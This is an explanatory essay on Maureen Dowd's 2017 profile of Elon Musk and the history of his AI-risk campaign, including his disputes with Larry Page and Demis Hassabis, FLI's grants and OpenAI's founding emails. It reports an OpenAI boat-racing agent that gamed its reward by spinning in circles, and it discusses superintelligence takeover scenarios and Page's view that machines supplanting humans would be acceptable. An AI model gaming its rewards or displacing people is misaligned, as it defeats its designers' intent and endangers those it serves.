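# Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair profile of Elon Musk and AI risk, and how it reads now

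## What the profile reported in 2017 and how it was received

In spring 2017, Vanity Fair published "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse", a profile by the American journalist Maureen Dowd. It describes Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and his campaign to convince the technology industry that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Dowd was best known for writing about politics. According to *Maureen Dowd*, a biography from her publisher Hachette Book Group, she joined the New York Times in 1983, became an opinion columnist there in 1995 and won a Pulitzer Prize in 1999 for columns on the Monica Lewinsky scandal.

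Most AI in use in 2017 did one narrow job, such as filtering spam or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Musk considered superintelligence an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Metz (2018) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Musk feared machines smarter than humans could turn against them. In August 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and warned on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

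Several other people and organisations recur in the story. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, game designer and former child chess prodigy, co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, which Google bought in January 2014. Larry Page co-founded Google and by 2017 ran its parent company, Alphabet. Sam Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory announced in December 2015. Musk also gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology.

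### What Dowd reported

This account of the profile relies on press coverage, not the magazine's text. The fullest summary is Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), published on 31 March. Dowd portrayed Musk as terrified of AI and at odds with Silicon Valley's eagerness for it. She reported that he wanted a settlement on Mars partly as a "bolt-hole" for people if AI turned on them, and that he had invested in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on the laboratory's work, not to make a fortune.

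Musk had been explaining his AI investments that way for nearly three years. In July 2014, *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014) described a CNBC interview in which Musk said he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of "scary outcomes". The column also mentioned Mars, saying psychopathic robots might chase humanity there. An investor's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but this one is somewhat more credible because Musk gave it well before he had a rival laboratory to promote.

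That rival laboratory was OpenAI, Musk's answer to the danger. It intended to build the technology itself, and Metz gave its goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. Some coverage was misleading about this. Newser described OpenAI as a billion-dollar nonprofit meant to provide oversight, including of Page, who Musk thought might create "something evil by accident", but OpenAI had no power to oversee Google or anyone else. That description also obscured how odd it was for Musk to propose making a dangerous technology safer by helping to develop it.

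In *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, Dowd (2023) recalled interviewing Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman at OpenAI's makeshift San Francisco headquarters in 2016. She wrote that the founders presented themselves as a guard against runaway AI and the people who might misuse it. "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves," Sutskever told her.

Musk's second remedy was a "neural lace", a mesh implanted in the brain. Newser reported his belief that people were only a handful of years from using one to communicate with their computers and phones. When someone at an FLI conference in January 2017 asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, Musk answered that people needed a direct connection between brains and machines, according to Metz. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million behind it, to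 build one.

### Doubts about Musk's motives

Some of Musk's critics questioned his motives instead of debating the danger. Newser reported that they called him a "drama queen" and said he was sounding the alarm to build his brand. Ashlee Vance, who had written a biography of Musk, told Dowd that Musk was sincere. Vance thought Musk was "brutally logical" and had concluded, after playing the scenario through in his head, that it ended badly for people.

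Evidence for Vance's view came out a year later. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited Musk to dinner at his Palo Alto home with two Facebook researchers and two other executives. The Facebook side tried to convince Musk that he was wrong about AI. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, told Metz that Musk said at the dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." No one had reported the dinner before 2018, so Musk can hardly have said this for publicity. He may also have had commercial motives.

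Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had just left the Chinese company Baidu, told Dowd it was fascinating how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I." He added that Musk saw "accurately that A.I. is going to create tremendous amounts of value". The remark hints that Musk had reasons besides fear for wanting a place in the field, though it isn't evidence that superintelligence is safe.

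Heather Clancy (2017) used Ng's words to support her own objection in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, a Fortune newsletter of 27 March. She warmly recommended the profile, above all for showing where well-known AI enthusiasts stood on the ethics, but her gut reaction was that Musk protested too much. Tesla's autonomous vehicles depended on machine learning, and so, she wrote, did the rockets SpaceX was developing. She wondered whether Musk was really frightened or putting on a show, and decided that the answer might not matter, since either way he was making people think about the subject.

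Musk could reply that Clancy had confused two kinds of AI. A program that steers a car performs a narrow task, and nobody expects it to outthink its makers, but Musk's warnings were about machines that could. A person can sell the first kind and fear the second without hypocrisy, much as a maker of X-ray machines can fear nuclear weapons.

I think this reply works for Tesla only up to a point.

Metz reported that a few weeks after the 2014 dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. Narrow and general AI draw on the same small pool of people and many of the same methods, so money spent on one tends to help the other. The distinction between them can't justify OpenAI, whose stated goal was to build what Musk feared, so he needed a different defence, about who should hold the power.

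### Kurzweil and Zuckerberg on the danger itself

Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, agreed with Musk about where AI was heading but not about how to feel about it. Dowd's 2014 column reported his forecasts that AI would match human intelligence by 2029 and that computers would overtake human brains by 2045, a moment he called the "singularity". In the profile, as quoted by Clancy, he said that "both the promise and peril are deeply intertwined". Kurzweil looked forward to a merger of people and machines, and Musk's neural lace was a step towards much the same thing, so they disagreed less than the word "crusade" implies.

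Zuckerberg rejected the fear. TheBlaze (2016) reported that in January 2016 he told a Facebook user the danger seemed "far-fetched" and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. He gave his main argument the next month in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, saying that machines serve people by default and would go on doing so "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported his reasoning that machines would overtake humans only if humans programmed them to, and that computers win at chess because people designed them to, not because they learned to by themselves.

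The chess example was poorly timed. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo, a program that owed its strength largely to learning and had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. Metz noted that two weeks earlier LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. AlphaGo could play only Go, so it did not show that a machine would acquire goals nobody gave it, but it did weaken the claim that programmers decide in advance what a machine will be able to do.

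Zuckerberg's qualification, "unless we really mess something up," also matters more than he suggested. Metz described an OpenAI system that researchers trained to win points in a boat-racing video game. It did so by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The researchers had made the ordinary mistake of rewarding points when they wanted the system to race. That mistake was harmless in a game, but Musk worried about mistakes of that kind in a machine too capable for anyone to correct.

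Zuckerberg and Musk both had commercial interests in the debate, though these don't settle who was right. In April 2016, the Fox Business investment article *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* pointed out that Facebook was relying on AI for its news feed and planned chatbots, and that Musk was leaning towards regulatory oversight of the technology.

### The email of 27 April 2016

On 27 April 2016, Alex Thompson of the New York Times asked Musk's office, on Dowd's behalf, for Musk's response to comments Zuckerberg had made since her interview with Musk, in particular the label "hysterical" and the talk of people who "fearmonger". Thompson had been Dowd's editorial assistant, according to *Thompson to depart Politico for Axios* (Ahmed, 2023). The exchange became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. *The OpenAI lawsuit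 became a master class*, in Fast Company Middle East, reported that Musk lost the case before a jury.

Thompson's summary made Zuckerberg sound harsher than he had been, because Döpfner had introduced the word "hysterical." In the exchange, which the Italian blog mantellini.it (2016) reproduced, Döpfner asked whether Musk's fear was valid or hysterical, and Zuckerberg replied, "I think it is more hysterical."

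A bigger problem is the line "Choose hope over fear", which Thompson offered as Zuckerberg's philosophy of AI. Zuckerberg had used nearly those words on 12 April at F8, Facebook's developer conference, but about another subject. In The Singju Post's transcript, he was talking about "fearful voices calling for building walls", and about efforts to slow immigration, reduce trade and cut off access to the internet. CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg talks drones, bots -- and takes a jab at Trump* (2016) described the passage as a dig at Donald Trump. Zuckerberg did discuss AI later in the speech, and he based his optimism on what it could do. He praised a system that could identify skin cancer from a photograph as accurately as the best doctors, and predicted that it would save lives.

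Musk answered the same day in a message to his aide Sam Teller. He wrote that powerful technologies had always been double-edged and that it would be foolish to assume AI was an exception, citing a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned "incredibly negative". He thought it wise to be cautious and to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and wrote that he and his partners had created OpenAI for this reason.

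This doesn't answer Zuckerberg, who had argued that machines would stay obedient, because Musk replied mostly about who would own them. An obedient superintelligence could make its owner dangerously powerful, and distributing the technology widely is a sensible response to that. But if the machine obeys nobody, wide distribution offers no protection and may add to the danger, because more people could then make the fatal mistake. The chatbot was Musk's only example of a machine misbehaving, and he did not connect it to the remedy he proposed.

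Thompson was probably gathering material for the Vanity Fair profile, but this is not established. Dowd interviewed OpenAI's founders that year, and Newser mentioned that the profile showed Zuckerberg "throwing shade" at Musk over AI. But Thompson wrote as a Times employee, Dowd also wrote a Times column, and he did not name the article he was working on. Neither Newser nor Clancy quoted Musk's reply.

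### The quarrel after the profile

The dispute intensified in the summer of 2017. Musk told the National Governors Association that he kept "sounding the alarm bell" but that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017). On 23 July, Zuckerberg answered a question about AI during a live video from his backyard barbecue, saying he did not understand "naysayers" with their doomsday scenarios and calling their attitude "pretty irresponsible". Axios (2017) quoted him as saying that AI would bring many improvements to people's lives within five to ten years. In his view, alarm could delay self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

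Musk and Zuckerberg were partly talking about different things. An analyst interviewed by TechNewsWorld thought that Musk had superintelligence in mind, while Zuckerberg was thinking of more limited systems, such as those that target advertising. Both could then be right, Zuckerberg about the next few years and Musk about what might follow. This does not explain all of their disagreement, since Zuckerberg had also told Döpfner that machines would go on serving people.

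Specialists disagreed as well. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Hassabis told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He said the threat had not arrived and researchers should use the time they had to prepare for it.

### The profile in *Notorious*

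*Notorious*, a collection of Dowd's celebrity portraits, includes one of Musk. Harper published it on 11 March 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews. By then Musk had become a political ally of President Trump, and reviewers read the portrait with that in mind. Samuel Leiter described the book's Musk as "not yet the president's partner in crime".

Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral, called the Musk chapter in Dowd's book the best essay explaining AI that he had seen. He did not say where the chapter first ran, and Dowd had also interviewed Musk by telephone when Musk was 49, for a piece that appeared in The Irish Times. But O'Dowd described a deeply researched account of the battle for control of AI, which fits the 2017 profile much better than the telephone interview. He was a friendly reader who praised nearly everything in the book. He thought the chapter should "scare the bejaysus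 out of everyone who contemplates the future", and he pointed out that Dowd had written it before Musk "lurched himself and America to the radical right".

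## Musk's dealings with Demis Hassabis and Larry Page, 2012 to 2016

Musk and Hassabis met in 2012 at a conference organised by the fund of Peter Thiel, an investor who had backed them both. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that Hassabis then secured a tour of SpaceX's headquarters and had lunch with Musk in the canteen.

### The canteen conversation

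Isaacson (2023) gives a full account of the lunch in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. Musk said he was building rockets to reach Mars because a settlement there might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and he promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

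In Metz and colleagues' version, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, told a more pointed version at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his version, Musk boasts that he has the most important project in science, and Hassabis replies that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk. After a long silence, Musk says he thinks he wants to do AI too.

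In all three versions, Hassabis gives the warning and Musk falls silent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the two of them had the conversation and every version must come from one or both of them. The versions differ on what Musk wanted afterwards. He wanted to keep watch on a dangerous technology in Isaacson's account and to own it in Mallaby's.

Hassabis's point weakens the case for the "bolt-hole" on Mars that Newser described in its summary of Dowd's profile. A superintelligence that could overpower humanity on Earth could presumably reach Mars too, and a small colony there would be easier to destroy. Musk heard this objection in 2012 but kept citing AI as a reason to settle Mars. In 2023 he told Isaacson, while talking about the approach of AI, that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder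 of loving robots as much as people* that Musk called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it" in court. A colony might still help against a lesser disaster, such as an AI-designed plague that stayed on Earth. Musk wanted to settle Mars before he feared AI, so AI can only have been an extra reason for going.

### Google buys DeepMind

A few weeks after the lunch, according to Isaacson, Musk told Larry Page about DeepMind. The two were old friends, and Musk often slept at Page's home when he was in Silicon Valley. Page found this funny and told Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance that Musk was "kind of homeless", as Fortune recalled in 2023. In their late-night conversations, Musk kept bringing up the dangers of AI, which Page dismissed.

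*Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, says Musk possibly prompted Google's purchase of DeepMind by bragging to Page about his stake in the company. Musk later tried to stop the sale. Page also had other reasons to be interested in DeepMind. His father had worked on early AI as an academic, and Page had seen a demonstration of DeepMind's system learning to play Atari games.

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues write that he changed his mind because the price of talent was rising. Google had just paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students, in an auction that DeepMind quickly dropped out of. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind. Its founders insisted that their technology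 not be put to military use and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Zuckerberg offered more money than Google did but refused these conditions.

Mallaby gives another reason why Hassabis turned Facebook down. Over dinner, Zuckerberg told Hassabis that AI was amazing. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3-D printing to see how Zuckerberg would react, and he was just as enthusiastic about those.

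Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and during a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", but Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Mallaby and Metz et al. put the price at about $650 million.

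Isaacson describes this as an attempt to stop Page from getting control of DeepMind, while Mallaby describes it as a takeover bid. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Hassabis gave a similar reason for choosing Google in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He said he knew he was in some ways underselling the company, but he cared more about the mission than the money, and Google's "enormous compute power" would speed it up. Hassabis now runs Google's AI work and has a strong incentive to speak well of the sale, but his account is consistent with his decision to turn down a higher offer from Facebook.

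In a scathing passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk tried to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity" and that, once rejected, he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested only to "keep an eye" on AI, but by then he had already tried to take over DeepMind. The two motives are compatible, since a person who is frightened of a technology may want to own it for that reason. But the stake was a poor safeguard, because it let Musk see DeepMind's work without giving him any power over it, and it ended, at a profit, when Google bought the company.

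### The safety board meeting of August 2015

The board that DeepMind's founders had demanded met for the first time on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Attendees included Page, Hassabis, Google's chair Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Isaacson calls it the board's "first and only meeting" and reports that Musk thought the whole thing was a sham.

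Hassabis came to think that it was Musk who had acted in bad faith. According to Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they learned about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him" by helping to set up OpenAI.

Emails from *Musk v. Altman* lend this some support. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. On 24 June he sent an outline of a laboratory, with Musk as one of five people governing it. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." He had therefore agreed to help set up a competitor seven weeks before he heard DeepMind's plans. The emails don't show that he used anything he learned from hearing them, and agreeing to an outline is not the same as founding a company, but Hassabis had good grounds for feeling deceived.

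The dates also cast doubt on the order of events in Isaacson's extract. There, Musk loses faith in the board, starts holding dinners about how to counter Google, urges President Obama at a May 2015 meeting to regulate AI, and then turns to Altman. If the board first met in August, its failure can't have prompted Musk to look for alternatives in the spring.

### The "speciesist" quarrel

The best-known episode in Musk and Page's friendship is an argument at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley. Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, at a three-day celebration of his 44th birthday. After dinner on the first night, the two men sat by a fire pit and argued about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it, while some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. Page, who spoke in a whisper because of a vocal cord ailment, said that people would eventually merge with intelligent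 machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours their own species. The word comes from animal ethics, where critics use it for people who discount an animal's suffering because it isn't human.

In Isaacson's fuller account of the reasoning, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. The argument assumes that a mind's value lies in its consciousness, whatever the mind is made of, and that machines can be conscious. People who accept both assumptions and still rank humans higher seem to be favouring their own kind.

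One of Musk's two answers to Page was that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe and nobody should let it go out. If the flicker matters because it is conscious, then conscious machines would keep it alight, so this answer counts against Page's view only if the machines that replaced humanity might have no experiences. That is a serious worry, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine and the mistake would be permanent.

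Musk's other answer was "Well, yes, I am pro-human." With this he accepted the charge, and the answer would apply even if machines had richer inner lives than people do. The position needs a defence, for example that people owe special loyalty to their own kind, as parents do to their children, but Musk isn't reported to have given one.

But Musk doesn't need that defence to resist Page's conclusion. Even if a digital mind is worth exactly as much as a human one, it doesn't follow that it may take a human's place. A stranger's life is worth as much as yours, but the stranger may not kill you to have your house. People who are alive now would lose their lives or their say over the future, and the quality of their successors wouldn't make up for that. The appeal to evolution doesn't help Page's case either, since natural selection determines which creatures survive, not which ones ought to.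 An essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* similarly criticises views like Page's as a version of "might makes right".

Musk now seems to accept part of Page's position. In October 2026, during a public argument about whether people may mistreat AI models, he wrote, "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*). A person can hold this view and still object to machines replacing people.

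### How far the story rests on Musk

Page's position gets harsher in Musk's later retellings. At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). In Isaacson's version, Page less bluntly asks why being surpassed would matter. In the Times version, he expects people to merge with machines, which isn't obviously extinction and is close to the "AI-human symbiosis" that Musk told the same court was Neuralink's goal.

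Musk gave the harshest version of the quarrel under oath, but he was also the plaintiff in a case where it helped him to have founded OpenAI for humanity's sake. His word isn't the only evidence that the quarrel happened, because Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who had been at the party, though they don't say which details those two supplied. None of these accounts includes Page's own version, so his views on replacing humanity are known almost entirely from Musk. Page's public remarks from those years were warm. In 2014 he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, and praised the aim of reaching Mars to "back up humanity", according to Fortune. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with indifference to human extinction, but they don't rule it out, and he may have said things at a party that he wouldn't say on a stage.

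The date is uncertain too. Isaacson puts the party in 2013. Roytburg reports that Musk testified about a meeting with Page in 2015, and Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) also describes the two men arguing bitterly about AI that summer. The later date has better support, particularly because Isaacson's extract also seems to put the safety board meeting too early. But Musk and Page argued about AI for years and may have had much the same fight twice.

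The date matters because Musk testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" If Page first said it in July 2015, this can't be literally true, because Musk had accepted Altman's outline in June. An insult in 2013 could have come first, but then Musk waited two years to act on it. In either case, he was trying to keep AI away from Page by the end of 2013, so the insult is better understood as a vivid example of a disagreement that was already motivating him.

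The insult doesn't seem to have ended the friendship, either. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk called the insult "the last straw". But in a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page broke with him for recruiting the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google to OpenAI in December 2015. Musk has continued to take Page's ideas seriously. Fraga (2026), in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*, reported him saying that Page might be right about exploring the galaxy by 2100 with probes that copy themselves.

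### The emails of February 2016

OpenAI was two months old when Musk wrote to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman on 19 February 2016 about DeepMind, which had revealed AlphaGo three weeks earlier. He thought the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind", by which he presumably meant AGI, was rising every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50% in two to three years, but would likely pass 10%. He gave no calculation and cited only DeepMind's resources. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his estimate was probably high on purpose. DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it gave at least even odds that DeepMind would not succeed by then.

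Three days later Musk was more emotional. When Brockman asked him how much to offer new researchers, Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote. If it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was writing privately, so he wasn't playing to the public, but he was urging his colleagues to spend more on hiring, and the threat from DeepMind helped his case.

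The phrase "one mind" has some basis in what Hassabis believed. According to Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis thought that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working on superintelligence together in a secluded research centre, so that nobody had to race. Musk portrayed this plan for building the technology carefully as a plan for ruling the world. He had a fair point about its consequences, since a single successful project would have no equal to restrain it, whatever its founder intended. His evidence about Hassabis's intentions was much weaker. Mallaby reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

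Musk's fear in these years was partly of AI itself. He argued with Page about extinction when he had nothing obvious to gain, and he asked Obama for regulation that could have bound his own companies. Page's attitude also gave Musk a respectable reason to care who controlled AI, because an owner who doesn't mind if humanity ends has little incentive to pay for safeguards.

That reason doesn't apply to Hassabis. He was the one who had warned Musk about AI, and he had made Google accept a safety board as a condition of buying DeepMind. If Musk's main worry had been a careless developer, Hassabis should have been among the people who worried him least. Yet the February emails are about DeepMind winning, and they don't mention an accident or a machine that disobeys its makers. By early 2016, at least when he wrote about DeepMind, Musk was chiefly afraid of who would control AI. In September 2017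 Sutskever described Musk's concern back to him as the fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to PC Gamer. In July 2026 Musk still said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

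## The FLI conferences and the founding of OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

Musk and Hassabis were still allies in public in January 2015, a year after Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Both spoke at a conference on the future of AI that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the organising committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Nick Bostrom and Ilya Sutskever attended, and Musk recruited Sutskever for OpenAI later that year. The organisers kept journalists away, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission.

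Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon, in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The term describes a machine that improves its own design, becomes better at improving itself, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. FLI published slides from the session's other three speakers but none from Musk. Most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?* People who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do, so the guess is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

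That month FLI issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists DeepMind's founders among the signatories, along with AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter was easy for a company to sign because supporting safety research didn't oblige anyone to change their plans.

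Musk's $10 million donation followed on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Kumar writes that this agreement moved Musk to give the money. Musk had been warning the public about AI since the previous summer, so he already believed it was dangerous, but the letter may have persuaded him that respectable scientists were willing to work on the problem.

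### What the $10 million paid for

FLI announced its first grants on 1 July 2015, awarding about $7 million to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Up to $6 million of this came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* records $1.5 million, about a fifth of the money, for Bostrom to set up a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre on AI strategy. Four smaller grants, totalling about $450,000, paid for conferences and teaching. The rest of the programme was mostly technical research, with some work on law, economics and weapons.

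Several of the technical projects addressed the kind of mistake that sent OpenAI's boat-racing program in circles. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people always choose well, so a machine using them might infer that someone who puts off seeing a doctor doesn't care about being ill. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University wanted systems to detect unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and ask a human for help. Paul Christiano proposed a system that would do whatever its human operator would have done if consulted.

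Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but described some flaws in the process. FLI had told finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions then dropped out, and Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have been one reason. It also thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The gap was unfortunate because DeepMind's most impressive systems already used deep learning, and OpenAI's would too.

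FLI awarded a second round of grants in 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants, all for work on AGI, including one on how to discourage laboratories from racing each other. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams had applied for a total of $47 million. The two rounds used about $8 million of Musk's pledge, and FLI's grant announcements don't account for the other $2 million.

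### Asilomar, January 2017

By the time FLI held its next conference, at Asilomar in California, many of the guests were competitors. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis and Page among the participants, along with Altman and Sutskever from OpenAI, LeCun from Facebook and Ng from Baidu. Musk was one of five sponsors, and he sat on a panel with Hassabis, Bostrom, Kurzweil and five others about what would happen if people built human-level AGI. This was the conference where he recommended connecting brains directly to machines.

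The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the guests agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. The organisers circulated a draft in advance, small groups reworked it at the conference, and a survey then measured support for each version of each principle. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

More than 800 people signed the principles, including Musk, Hassabis and Kurzweil, according to GeekWire. One principle is that superintelligence should be for "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Musk had accused DeepMind less than a year earlier of wanting "one mind to rule the world", but he and Hassabis could both sign this principle because it makes nobody responsible for judging whether a laboratory complies. Another principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that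 improves itself, but doesn't specify them. The principles needed 90% support from rival companies and their critics, so they were unlikely to include anything that would seriously inconvenience one of them.

Some signatories still had reservations. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted a principle warning against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But he worried that it implied an immediate danger and would distract people from more likely problems, such as job losses or a terrorist deliberately programming an AI to kill.

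### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI began with an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, four months after the Puerto Rico conference. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and concluded, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." So he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would recruit many of the top 50 researchers, pay them as well as a start-up might and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

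Altman's argument has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AI, people can affect when it arrives, and a well-funded new laboratory would probably make it arrive sooner. That might be justified if the alternative was an AGI controlled by a careless Google, but neither Altman's email nor Musk's reply mentions the drawback.

In June, Altman suggested starting with seven to ten people. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern it. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Although the plan aimed to spread power widely, it left the hardest decisions about that power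 to these five rich men. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By 20 November the five had become a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company).

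OpenAI (2024) later published this exchange under the heading "OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which Elon questioned". The heading is accurate, but Musk's comment was a brief one about pay and incentives, and he went on to back the nonprofit. Still, the email makes it hard to believe that the nonprofit form was essential to him from the start. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* that when OpenAI's lawyer asked about these emails, Musk complained that the questions were designed to trick him.

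The last few weeks before the launch were mostly about hiring. Musk told Altman on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of 11 December, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it", and that its people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. He asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked only whether Sutskever was "a solid yes". He was, and OpenAI announced its launch that afternoon. Altman's account of DeepMind's actions was secondhand, and the emails don't include DeepMind's version.

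The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' pay from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Even so, Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one recruit about $1.25 million, and that a candidate who was close to joining OpenAI earned $800,000 at Facebook. Researchers who turned down that much money probably believed in the mission, or at least wanted to work with the other people who had joined.

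### The billion dollars

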